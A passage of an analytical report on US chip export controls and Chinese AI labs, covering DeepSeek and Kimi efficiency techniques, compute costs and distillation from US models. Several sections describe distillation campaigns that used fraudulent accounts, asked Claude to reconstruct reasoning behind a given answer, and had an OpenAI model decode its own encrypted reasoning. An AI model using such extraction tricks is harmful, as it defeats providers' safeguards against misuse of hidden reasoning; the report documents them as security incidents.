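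The disagreement is partly due to the policies having different effects. A company on the Entity List loses suppliers and research partners at once, while a control on particular products mainly gives companies a reason to replace those products. Liu et al. and Cao et al. both found more patenting among companies further up the supply chain, although the increase in Cao et al. was modest.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) looked at fields of technology instead of companies. In fields that the United States restricted, American applicants filed 12 to 40 percent fewer patents in China than they did in other fields, and no other group's filings there fell significantly. The restrictions seem to have reduced the flow of American technology into China without reducing Chinese companies' patenting at home.

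Given these results, the chip controls have probably increased research at Chinese companies that make memory and chipmaking machines. The results provide much less evidence about how many AI chips China makes. None of the studies measures how the October 2022 rules affected chip production, and a company can file many HBM patents while most of the stacks it makes still fail.

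## Efficiency gains by Chinese labs

A lab that cannot get more chips can still try to use the ones it has more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains the methods in enough detail that several other labs have copied them.

### What each technique in DeepSeek-V3 saves

Most of V3's savings in computation come from its mixture-of-experts layers. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps to process every token. V3 divides most of its 671 billion parameters into small networks called experts. Each of these layers has one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which a router picks the eight that suit the token best. As a result, only 37 billion parameters are active for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that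 training takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model. V3 outperforms that model on most tests.

Without correction, the router would send most tokens to a few experts, and the chips holding the others would sit idle. Labs usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. Instead, DeepSeek slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones after each training step.

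Mixture-of-experts layers do not save memory, because every expert has to stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the eight 80-gigabyte chips in an H800 server can hold. Servers therefore have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts.

DeepSeek's V3 saves memory on the key-value cache, the record that a model keeps of each conversation. An attention layer, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, has many "heads" working in parallel. For every earlier token, it normally stores separate lists of numbers for many of these heads. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, stores one short list from which the layer can rebuild the rest. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 516, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The smaller cache makes it cheaper to generate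 text, both for users and in reinforcement learning, but hardly affects the main training run.

The third technique is 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit but can represent only a few distinct values. Labs scale each block of numbers to fit the available range, so one extreme value can push all the others in the block towards zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale, which limits the effect of an extreme value to its own group. It also found that the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, which caused errors of almost 2 percent in one test. It fixed this by moving the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

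DeepSeek's last big problem was communication between chips. Sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the computation itself, so chips that did one and then the other would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets a chip compute on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and sent it across the network only once per server before passing it along the faster links inside. At best, this nearly halves the training time. To do this, DeepSeek had to keep two copies of the parameters and reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data.

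V3 also learns to predict the token after next. This improves the model slightly and can speed up replies by letting the model predict a token ahead and then check it.

### The training run and its $5.6 million price

V3's training compute follows from its active parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token includes attention, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Either total is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier.

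The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second

V3's training throughput was 35 percent of an H800's 16-bit peak, slightly above the 30 percent a lab can expect from ordinary 16-bit training. Using 8-bit arithmetic therefore came nowhere near doubling V3's training speed. The data traffic between experts may have offset the gain.

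DeepSeek spent another 119,000 chip-hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on the final stages of training. It priced the total at an assumed rent:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek states that this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of training the R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. The figure is based on a rental price of $2 an hour. Buying 2,048 chips at $25,000 each, roughly what an H100 cost in 2023, would have cost about $51 million, not counting servers and networking.

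DeepSeek's unreported research spending was probably several times the published figure. If the final run made up 12 to 23 percent of research compute spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek spent between $24 million and $46 million on compute to produce V3. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that the reported $4.6 million cost of Kimi K2 Thinking was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

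The $5.6 million figure is still informative as the cost of one final training run, but it is not comparable to a US lab's whole budget.

### DeepSeek V4 and long texts

By 2026, labs wanted models that could process very long texts, such as a whole software project. Ordinary attention requires a lot of computation on such texts because the model compares each new token with every earlier one.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, alternates between two kinds of compressed attention, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One kind merges the records of every few tokens into one and uses only the most relevant merged records, while the other merges much larger groups and uses all of them. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needed, even though it has more active parameters.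 These are DeepSeek's own estimates for the most favourable case. The saving is much smaller on a short question, because attention is then a small part of the work.

V4 Pro did not need less training compute than V3. It has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is three times V3's total. V4 Flash, the smaller version, is better evidence of progress. It has 13 billion active parameters, and training it on 32 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three-quarters of V3's total. Before the final stages of training, it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. V3.2 is a later model of the same size as V3, and V4 Flash needs about a third as much arithmetic as either to process each token.

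DeepSeek also improved on DualPipe. Its new code divides the experts into small waves, so a chip can start computing on the first wave while data for the others is still arriving. On both Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made serving 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap. DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support 6.1 trillion operations per second. At full 8-bit speed, an H100 would need links of about 320 gigabytes per second. An H20 would need only 48, which a standard network card can supply, so with this design its slow arithmetic limits a lab long before its links do.

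### Kimi K3: better methods and more compute

Only 104 billion of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). The model's router picks 16 of 896 experts.

Moonshot also changed the attention in K3, where 69 of the 93 attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention. This replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table for each head. For each new token, the layer fades the table's old contents, removes whatever it had stored under a similar key, and writes in the new entry. A fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a long text, so the other 24 layers keep a full cache, compressed with DeepSeek's method.

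The engineering blogger codepointer calculates in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's cache grows by 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used DeepSeek's method. At a million tokens, the cache takes up about 28 gigabytes instead of 107. Below roughly 2,900 tokens, K3's design uses more memory than the one it replaced, because its tables are full-sized from the start.

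Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2, meaning that the model gets that much more from a given amount of compute. The figure combines gains from the new architecture with those from better data and training methods, and no outsider has reproduced it.

K3 also used much more compute than K2. It has more than three times as many active parameters, so each training token required more than three times as much compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, the run took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times as much as K2. The 20,000 H200s that Moonshot reportedly used could do that in about 40 days. Even if K3 was trained on no more tokens than K2, the increase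 in compute would have exceeded the 2.5-fold gain from better methods.

The developers measured most of these savings themselves. One outside test, *JFinBench* (2026), used questions from recent Japanese finance exams. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with roughly half a trillion parameters, outscored Kimi K2.6 and Mistral's Large 4, which each have about a trillion. But among the nine open-weight models tested, larger ones generally scored higher.

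### Whether scarcity produced these methods

Chinese labs have said that a shortage of compute shaped their work. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and that this forced the company to focus on research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that they fitted each design decision to the limits of their hardware.

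These statements are believable but not impartial, since a reputation for doing more with less helps a lab attract customers and investors. They also don't separate the export controls from an ordinary lack of money. A better test is to ask which techniques would have been pointless on unrestricted chips, and which ones other people had already invented:

| Technique | Limit of restricted chips that it addresses | Earlier work |
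|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | None in particular | Google, from 2017 |
| Compressed attention memory | None in particular | Google, from 2019, with simpler methods |
| 8-bit training | None in particular | Nvidia, Microsoft and others, from 2022 |
| Predicting several tokens | None in particular | Meta, 2024 |
| Muon, a training algorithm used for K2, K3 and V4 | None in particular | Keller Jordan and others in the US, 2024 |
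| Kimi Delta Attention | None in particular | MIT and Nvidia, 2024 |
| Overlapping computation with traffic | Slow links, in part | Microsoft and others, from 2018 |
| Training without splitting layers between chips | The H800's slower links | – |
| Serving code for Huawei chips | Lack of Nvidia chips | – |

Only the last two rows show clear responses to the controls. Many labs split each layer's arithmetic among the chips in a server, which causes heavy traffic on the links that Nvidia slowed for the H800. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to avoid splitting layers this way.

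DualPipe is a less clear example of a workaround for export controls than its reputation suggests. The traffic it hides behind computation runs mostly between servers, over network cards that carry 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. US rules did not slow those cards, and many H100 clusters use the same ones. A lab training a model with hundreds of experts on H100s would have faced much the same bottleneck. The imprecise addition that DeepSeek had to fix in 8-bit training is not unique to restricted chips either, because the H800 and H100 have the same arithmetic circuits.

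South Korean developers have made similar choices, although they can buy Nvidia's best chips. SK Telecom's model has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. These companies have much smaller budgets than OpenAI, and that seems to be reason enough to want such a design.

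Rich labs also have plenty to gain from efficiency. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost roughly $500 million, so a method that halved the compute would have saved it $250 million. The same method would have saved DeepSeek less than $3 million on V3. Scarce compute may have more effect on a lab's willingness to take risks, since DeepSeek was the first to show that 8-bit training worked on a model as large as V3.

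The claim that chip scarcity drove these efficiency gains is hard to test further. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no record from before them. American labs publish little about their architectures, so some may have used the same methods earlier without disclosing it. The evidence fits a modest version of the claim, in which scarcity made Chinese labs put more effort into efficiency and shaped how they wrote their code, but most of the savings come from ideas that were already known and that any lab would want.

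### What labs with more chips gain from the same methods

Even if the controls caused these gains, the gains may not have shortened China's lag, because labs with more chips can use the published methods too. A lab with ten times the chips that adopted them would still have ten times the effective compute.

There is good evidence that published methods spread quickly. Moonshot used DeepSeek's compressed attention in K2 and K3. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, which Moonshot had adapted for large models. SK Telecom used Moonshot's findings to choose the number of attention heads in its model, and Motif 3 uses a modified form of the connections between layers in V4. Moonshot also released six of its K3 engineering tools under licences that let anyone reuse them, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis. Outsiders can't tell how much of this work US labs have adopted,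 but nothing prevents those labs from using it.

Some of the methods work even better on chips that Chinese labs are not allowed to buy. A design that spreads hundreds of experts over many chips benefits from fast connections between them. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could write a reply if traffic between chips were the only limit. On a network of 50 gigabytes per second, each layer would take 121 microseconds to send a batch of tokens to its experts and back. In Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, whose links carry 900 gigabytes per second, it would take 6.7 microseconds, raising the maximum speed from 67 tokens per second to about 1,200. DeepSeek calls this purely theoretical, but Nvidia has since reported that V4 Pro does 30 times as much work per watt on that system as on H200s at a similar speed for each user. Nvidia is advertising its own product, however, and probably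 chose a comparison that flatters it.

Copying a new method takes time, which gives the lab that invented it a temporary advantage. A US lab in the middle of a long training run, for example, can't easily switch to a new architecture and may have to wait for its next model. Chinese labs give up some of this advantage by publishing their methods. US labs are more secretive, so Chinese labs learn much less about American methods than US labs can learn about Chinese ones.

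Chinese labs say they still trail the frontier despite their efficiency gains. DeepSeek put V4 Pro about three to six months behind in reasoning, and Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Cheap models and their customers

The usual reply is that a lab can win customers without having the best model. A company that wants to sort documents or fix routine software bugs may prefer a much cheaper model that is six months behind.

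DeepSeek's V3 costs little to run. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each of DeepSeek's H800s generates an average of 1,850 tokens per second for users. That is about 6.7 million an hour, so at $2 an hour per chip, a million tokens of output cost about 30 cents in chip time, not counting the chips that process users' prompts.

Some American companies use Kimi. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built one of its own models with Kimi's help, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for "lower-level work". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that US labs are "clearly worried" (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). He argued that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open-weight models. Mozilla promotes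 open-source AI, so he is not a neutral judge.

But Moonshot's best model is no longer especially cheap. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Axios describes this as well below the prices of competing premium models, while *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a discount substitute. K3 undercuts the most expensive American models, but by much less than R1 did. It costs more to run than R1 because it has 104 billion active parameters, nearly three times as many.

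Popularity also doesn't always bring in money for research. A company that runs an open-weight model on rented chips pays the cloud provider. If customers use Moonshot's own service instead, Moonshot needs chips to serve them, which leaves fewer for experiments. Cheap models are therefore a good reason to expect Chinese AI to spread, but a weaker reason to expect the lag to shrink.

### How fast methods improve in each country

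Nobody seems to have measured algorithmic progress separately for China and the United States. The closest figure to a Chinese rate is Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in the year between K2 and K3, which comes from one company's comparison of its own models. The leading US labs publish no equivalent figure and usually don't disclose the training compute that outsiders would need to calculate one.

Outside estimates allow a rough comparison of the compute that US and Chinese labs have needed for similar results. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5's capability score three months after GPT-5's release, using about a sixteenth of the training compute. At the rate that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, has been improving its models, gaining five points takes a little over four months.

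That does not mean Moonshot's methods were 16 times as good. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and matching a level of performance is easier than reaching it first, because the follower knows which approaches work and may also be able to train on the leader's outputs.

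## Training on the outputs of US models

Distillation means training a model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, says the practice is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Chinese labs have to reach it through resellers or false accounts.

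### How a teacher replaces trial and error

Reinforcement learning is expensive on hard problems, because a model may fail many times before it finds a solution to learn from:

tokens per success = tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

If a model writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it generates about 10 million tokens for each correct solution. A teacher model that succeeds half the time generates only 20,000. The first model can then train on the teacher's worked answer as it would on any other text. Once it solves such problems fairly often, it can improve through its own attempts.

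A teacher model can also grade the student's answers or write new problems for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese labs using Claude in all these ways. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so it didn't have to build its own grader. A lab that buys answers, grades and tasks also needs fewer experiments to learn what makes good training data.

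A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on another model's answers is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

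### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek has shown how well distillation can work by using its own R1 as the teacher. It trained several Qwen models on R1's answers, with these results on a mathematics contest (AIME) and on GPQA-Diamond's science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 80% | 72% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 73% | 62% |
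| Qwen student | 7 billion | 56% | 49% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 29% | 34% |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. For the largest student, that is very little computation:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Training R1 itself took about 5,000 times as much compute. But Alibaba had already trained the student model on about 18 trillion tokens of general text, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as R1. Distillation greatly reduced the compute needed for the last stage of training, but not for the first.

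Epoch AI thinks that distillation probably makes a lab's compute several times more effective across a broad range of skills, but less than ten times, though it calls the evidence patchy. For example, Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its method, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Distilled models also tend to do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and a small model cannot hold all the knowledge of the larger model it is distilled from.

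*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that even this overstates what Chinese labs gain. In Beren's view, distilled answers mostly give a model a start, and the large gains come from the lab's own reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. In January 2025 DeepSeek tested this with R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason without worked examples and scored 71 percent on AIME, compared with R1's 80 percent. Beren thinks that if US companies shut Chinese labs out, the labs could pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as US labs pay people through data companies such as Scale and Surge. That would be slower and much more expensive. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils other labs' models, so he has some reason to downplay the practice, but R1-Zero is good evidence for his main point.

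### The campaigns that US companies describe

Suspicions about DeepSeek began before R1. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in February 2026. It accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other labs' exchanges were equally long, the totals would be:

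| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion |

MiniMax and Moonshot would each have had several times the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1, and DeepSeek less than a third. These figures cover only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic caught.

Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders cannot check its logs. Still, its claims are specific enough that the labs could have disputed them.

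The most valuable output is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation. DeepSeek got around such limits by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it.

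In July 2026 OpenAI found people using a more direct method. OpenAI gives users a model's reasoning only in encrypted form. The attackers copied the encrypted text into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to the first week of July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and shut the campaign down on 28 July. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no evidence for this, citing security.

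Those two days of prompts were not enough to train a model. Even at 20,000 tokens of reasoning each, they would have yielded 320 million tokens, less than a tenth of the number used to distill R1.

### The advisory of September 2026

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but do not accuse it of directing them.

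The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly used but gives no data to check the lists against, and the list for DeepSeek cannot be right as written. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both were released by January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 US models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but that would not explain GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. Microsoft's observations from 2024 are better evidence about the original R1 than this list.

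The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. That data may have cost little to buy. At Anthropic's list price of $15 per million output tokens for its mid-sized Sonnet models, even 100 billion tokens would have cost $1.5 million, and the labs buying the data cut their costs by sharing subscriptions. The figure also leaves out a larger cost, the money US labs had spent to build the models that generated the data.

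### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

In July 2026, Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The September advisory repeated the claim. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

The dates rule out the strongest version of the accusation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and the US government had the model withdrawn for part of that time. Moonshot must have settled K3's design and done most of its training before Fable 5 existed. But 37 days is long enough to use Fable 5 in the final stages. If Moonshot had collected 100 billion tokens, training K3 on them would have taken:

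6 × 104 billion × 100 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP

The 20,000 H200s that Moonshot reportedly used could do that in about three hours. Collecting the answers would have taken much longer. MiniMax had shown that a lab can switch to a new model quickly.

A Moonshot representative replied that K3's gains came mainly from original architecture, not from copying existing models, according to She Zongming, a commentator writing for the Chinese news site ifeng in October 2026. Moonshot could not have learned K3's attention design or its routing among experts from Claude's answers, but it could still have trained K3 on those answers.

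K3's uneven abilities are indirect evidence that it was trained on a US model's outputs. K3 was close to the frontier in coding and agent tasks but far behind in turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's outputs, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's safety filters block such requests. British and American government testers switched those filters off when they tested the US models, so they saw skills that a company training on the models' outputs could not easily have copied.

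That fits the result, but so do other explanations. K3 was also weak in research mathematics, which the filters do not block. Most customers pay for coding, so Moonshot had good reason to concentrate on it anyway. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a case where a Chinese model was not inferior. K3.1 Pro also did well on simulated network attacks three months after K3, even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training data.

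### What Chinese officials and developers say

China's embassy in Washington called a White House memo on distillation "pure slander" in April 2026, according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The embassy dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies named in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

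Chinese officials were less combative in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents establishes that distillation is common in China. But the papers it describes mostly concern smaller models and older teacher models such as GPT-4o, so they cannot show how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models.

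### The quiet autumn of 2026

She Zongming calls Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. If distillation were the main reason Chinese labs kept up, they should have fallen behind once US labs made it harder, and in August and September 2026 they seemed to. OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their defences, and Chinese labs released only "Flash" models, which favour speed and low cost, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. He writes that many people took the lack of Chinese flagships as proof that the labs had depended on distillation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro early on 24 October, Beijing time. It came within about two months of the frontier on one index, though it was further behind on tests with hidden answers.

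The lack of new releases was weak evidence from the start, because it had lasted only two months. Moonshot had released a new model about every three months since November 2025, so it was not late. The other labs' flagship models may have been delayed by a shortage of chips or by the length of their training runs.

K3.1 Pro is weak evidence too, because nobody had cut Moonshot off from the outputs of US models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports how often the company's testers could extract a model's hidden reasoning from earlier prompts. They succeeded 54 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September, and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only in November, after K3.1 Pro was out. Moonshot could also keep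 using any answers it had already collected. It built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so whatever K3 had learned from US models carried over.

The episode counts against the claim that Chinese progress would stop soon after US labs tightened access. Moonshot improved K3 mainly with more reinforcement learning, as one would expect if Beren's argument is right. But the episode is weak evidence about how a Chinese lab would fare after a year without new US outputs.

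OpenAI has since found that, in its tests on coding and defensive security, student models trained on a model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it, which gives the company another reason to guard the reasoning. If the new protection holds, Chinese labs can still collect final answers, but these are less useful for training than the reasoning.

### What distillation means for judging the chip controls

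Anthropic argues that people mistake progress from distillation for proof that export controls don't work. A Chinese lab with a tenth of a US lab's compute may trail by only a few months if distillation triples what it gets from each chip. Someone who looked only at the lag would greatly underestimate the lab's compute shortage. A short lag is therefore weaker evidence that the chip controls have failed when it depends partly on access to US models.

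Anthropic goes further and argues that the controls limit distillation itself, because distilling at scale requires advanced chips. The first stage of training and the reinforcement learning that follows do require them, but learning from a US model's answers hardly does. Training K3 on 100 billion tokens would take less than a day even on 20,000 H20 chips, which US rules allowed China to buy for much of 2024 and 2025.

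Distillation doesn't show that the controls worked, either. Chinese labs would have had good reason to distil US models even if they could have bought any chip they wanted, since it saves money and research time as well as compute. Distillation also requires access to the outputs of a more advanced model, a limit that more chips would not remove. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, other labs had few or no outputs to copy.

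A longer test of how Chinese labs perform without the outputs of US models may now be starting. But OpenAI released its better-protected model in the same month that the US government restricted the renting of chips abroad, so if Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was the cause.

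## Whether computing power, talent or money limits Chinese labs most

Chinese labs could trail the US frontier because they have too few chips, too few first-rate researchers or too little money. The export controls restrict chips, so they matter most if the labs mainly lack chips.

Each explanation predicts different behaviour. A lab short of compute should ration its experiments, release flagship models late, turn users away and raise prices. A lab short of talent should gain little from extra chips, because its researchers would not know how to use them well. A lab short of money should leave available chips unbought.

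### What lab leaders say

In July 2026, minutes leaked from a four-hour meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed every difference between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and said it had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

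Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* mentions reports that the leak made Liang so angry that he paused a new funding round, which suggests the minutes are genuine. But he was raising money at the time, so he may have had a reason to blame chips rather than talent, because investors can help fix a chip shortage but would be put off by a weak research team. On the other hand, he gave them a much longer lag than the three to six months in DeepSeek's own V4 report, which would probably make the company less attractive to them.

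Liang had also blamed chips two years earlier, when he was not raising money. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The problem, he said, was the ban on advanced chips. But he also said that Chinese companies lacked the confidence to innovate and did not know how to organise talented people. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because of weaker data. This fourfold disadvantage comes from know-how, so more chips alone would not remove it.

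ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports what other lab leaders said at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, thought that US compute might exceed China's by ten to a hundred times. He said that US labs put much of their compute into next-generation research, while his team used the vast majority of its own to serve customers. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, named chipmaking machines and software as bottlenecks, but he thought China's shortage of people willing to take very risky bets mattered more. He said that Chinese teams can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has shown that it works.

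All three agree that compute is short but disagree about how much other factors matter. A chip shortage is also a convenient explanation for an executive, because it puts the blame on Washington. How the labs have used their compute is better evidence than what their executives say.

### Experiments and final training runs

Denain and Wu's estimates, mentioned earlier, also show how much money each lab has for experiments and other work besides final training runs:

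| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 10% | 12% | 23% |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $189 million | $109 million |

Excluding final training runs, OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. A researcher at a Chinese lab therefore has far less chance of testing a new idea at a useful scale.

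The shares are harder to interpret because a lab that had to cut its experiments sharply would spend a larger share on final runs, but so would one that copied its rivals and needed fewer experiments. Only MiniMax has a clearly higher share, and much of that comes from its Hailuo video models. Without them its share falls to about 12 percent, though this is a lower limit because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind Hailuo from the total. The two Chinese labs seem to divide their smaller budgets between experiments and final runs in much the same way as OpenAI does.

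Lin's account of serving customers does not fit Z.ai, at least in early 2025. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which repeats figures from Epoch AI, puts research compute at 58 percent of Z.ai's total spending. All compute, including the chips that served users, took between 57 and 70 percent of spending at each of the three companies compared, so serving users took at most 12 percent of Z.ai's. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so Lin's team may have faced far more customer demand than a start-up like Z.ai did.

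Lin also said that in 2023 his team lacked the resources to try every idea on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion. This is weak evidence of an unusual shortage, because US labs test ideas on small models too.

### Turning users away and raising prices

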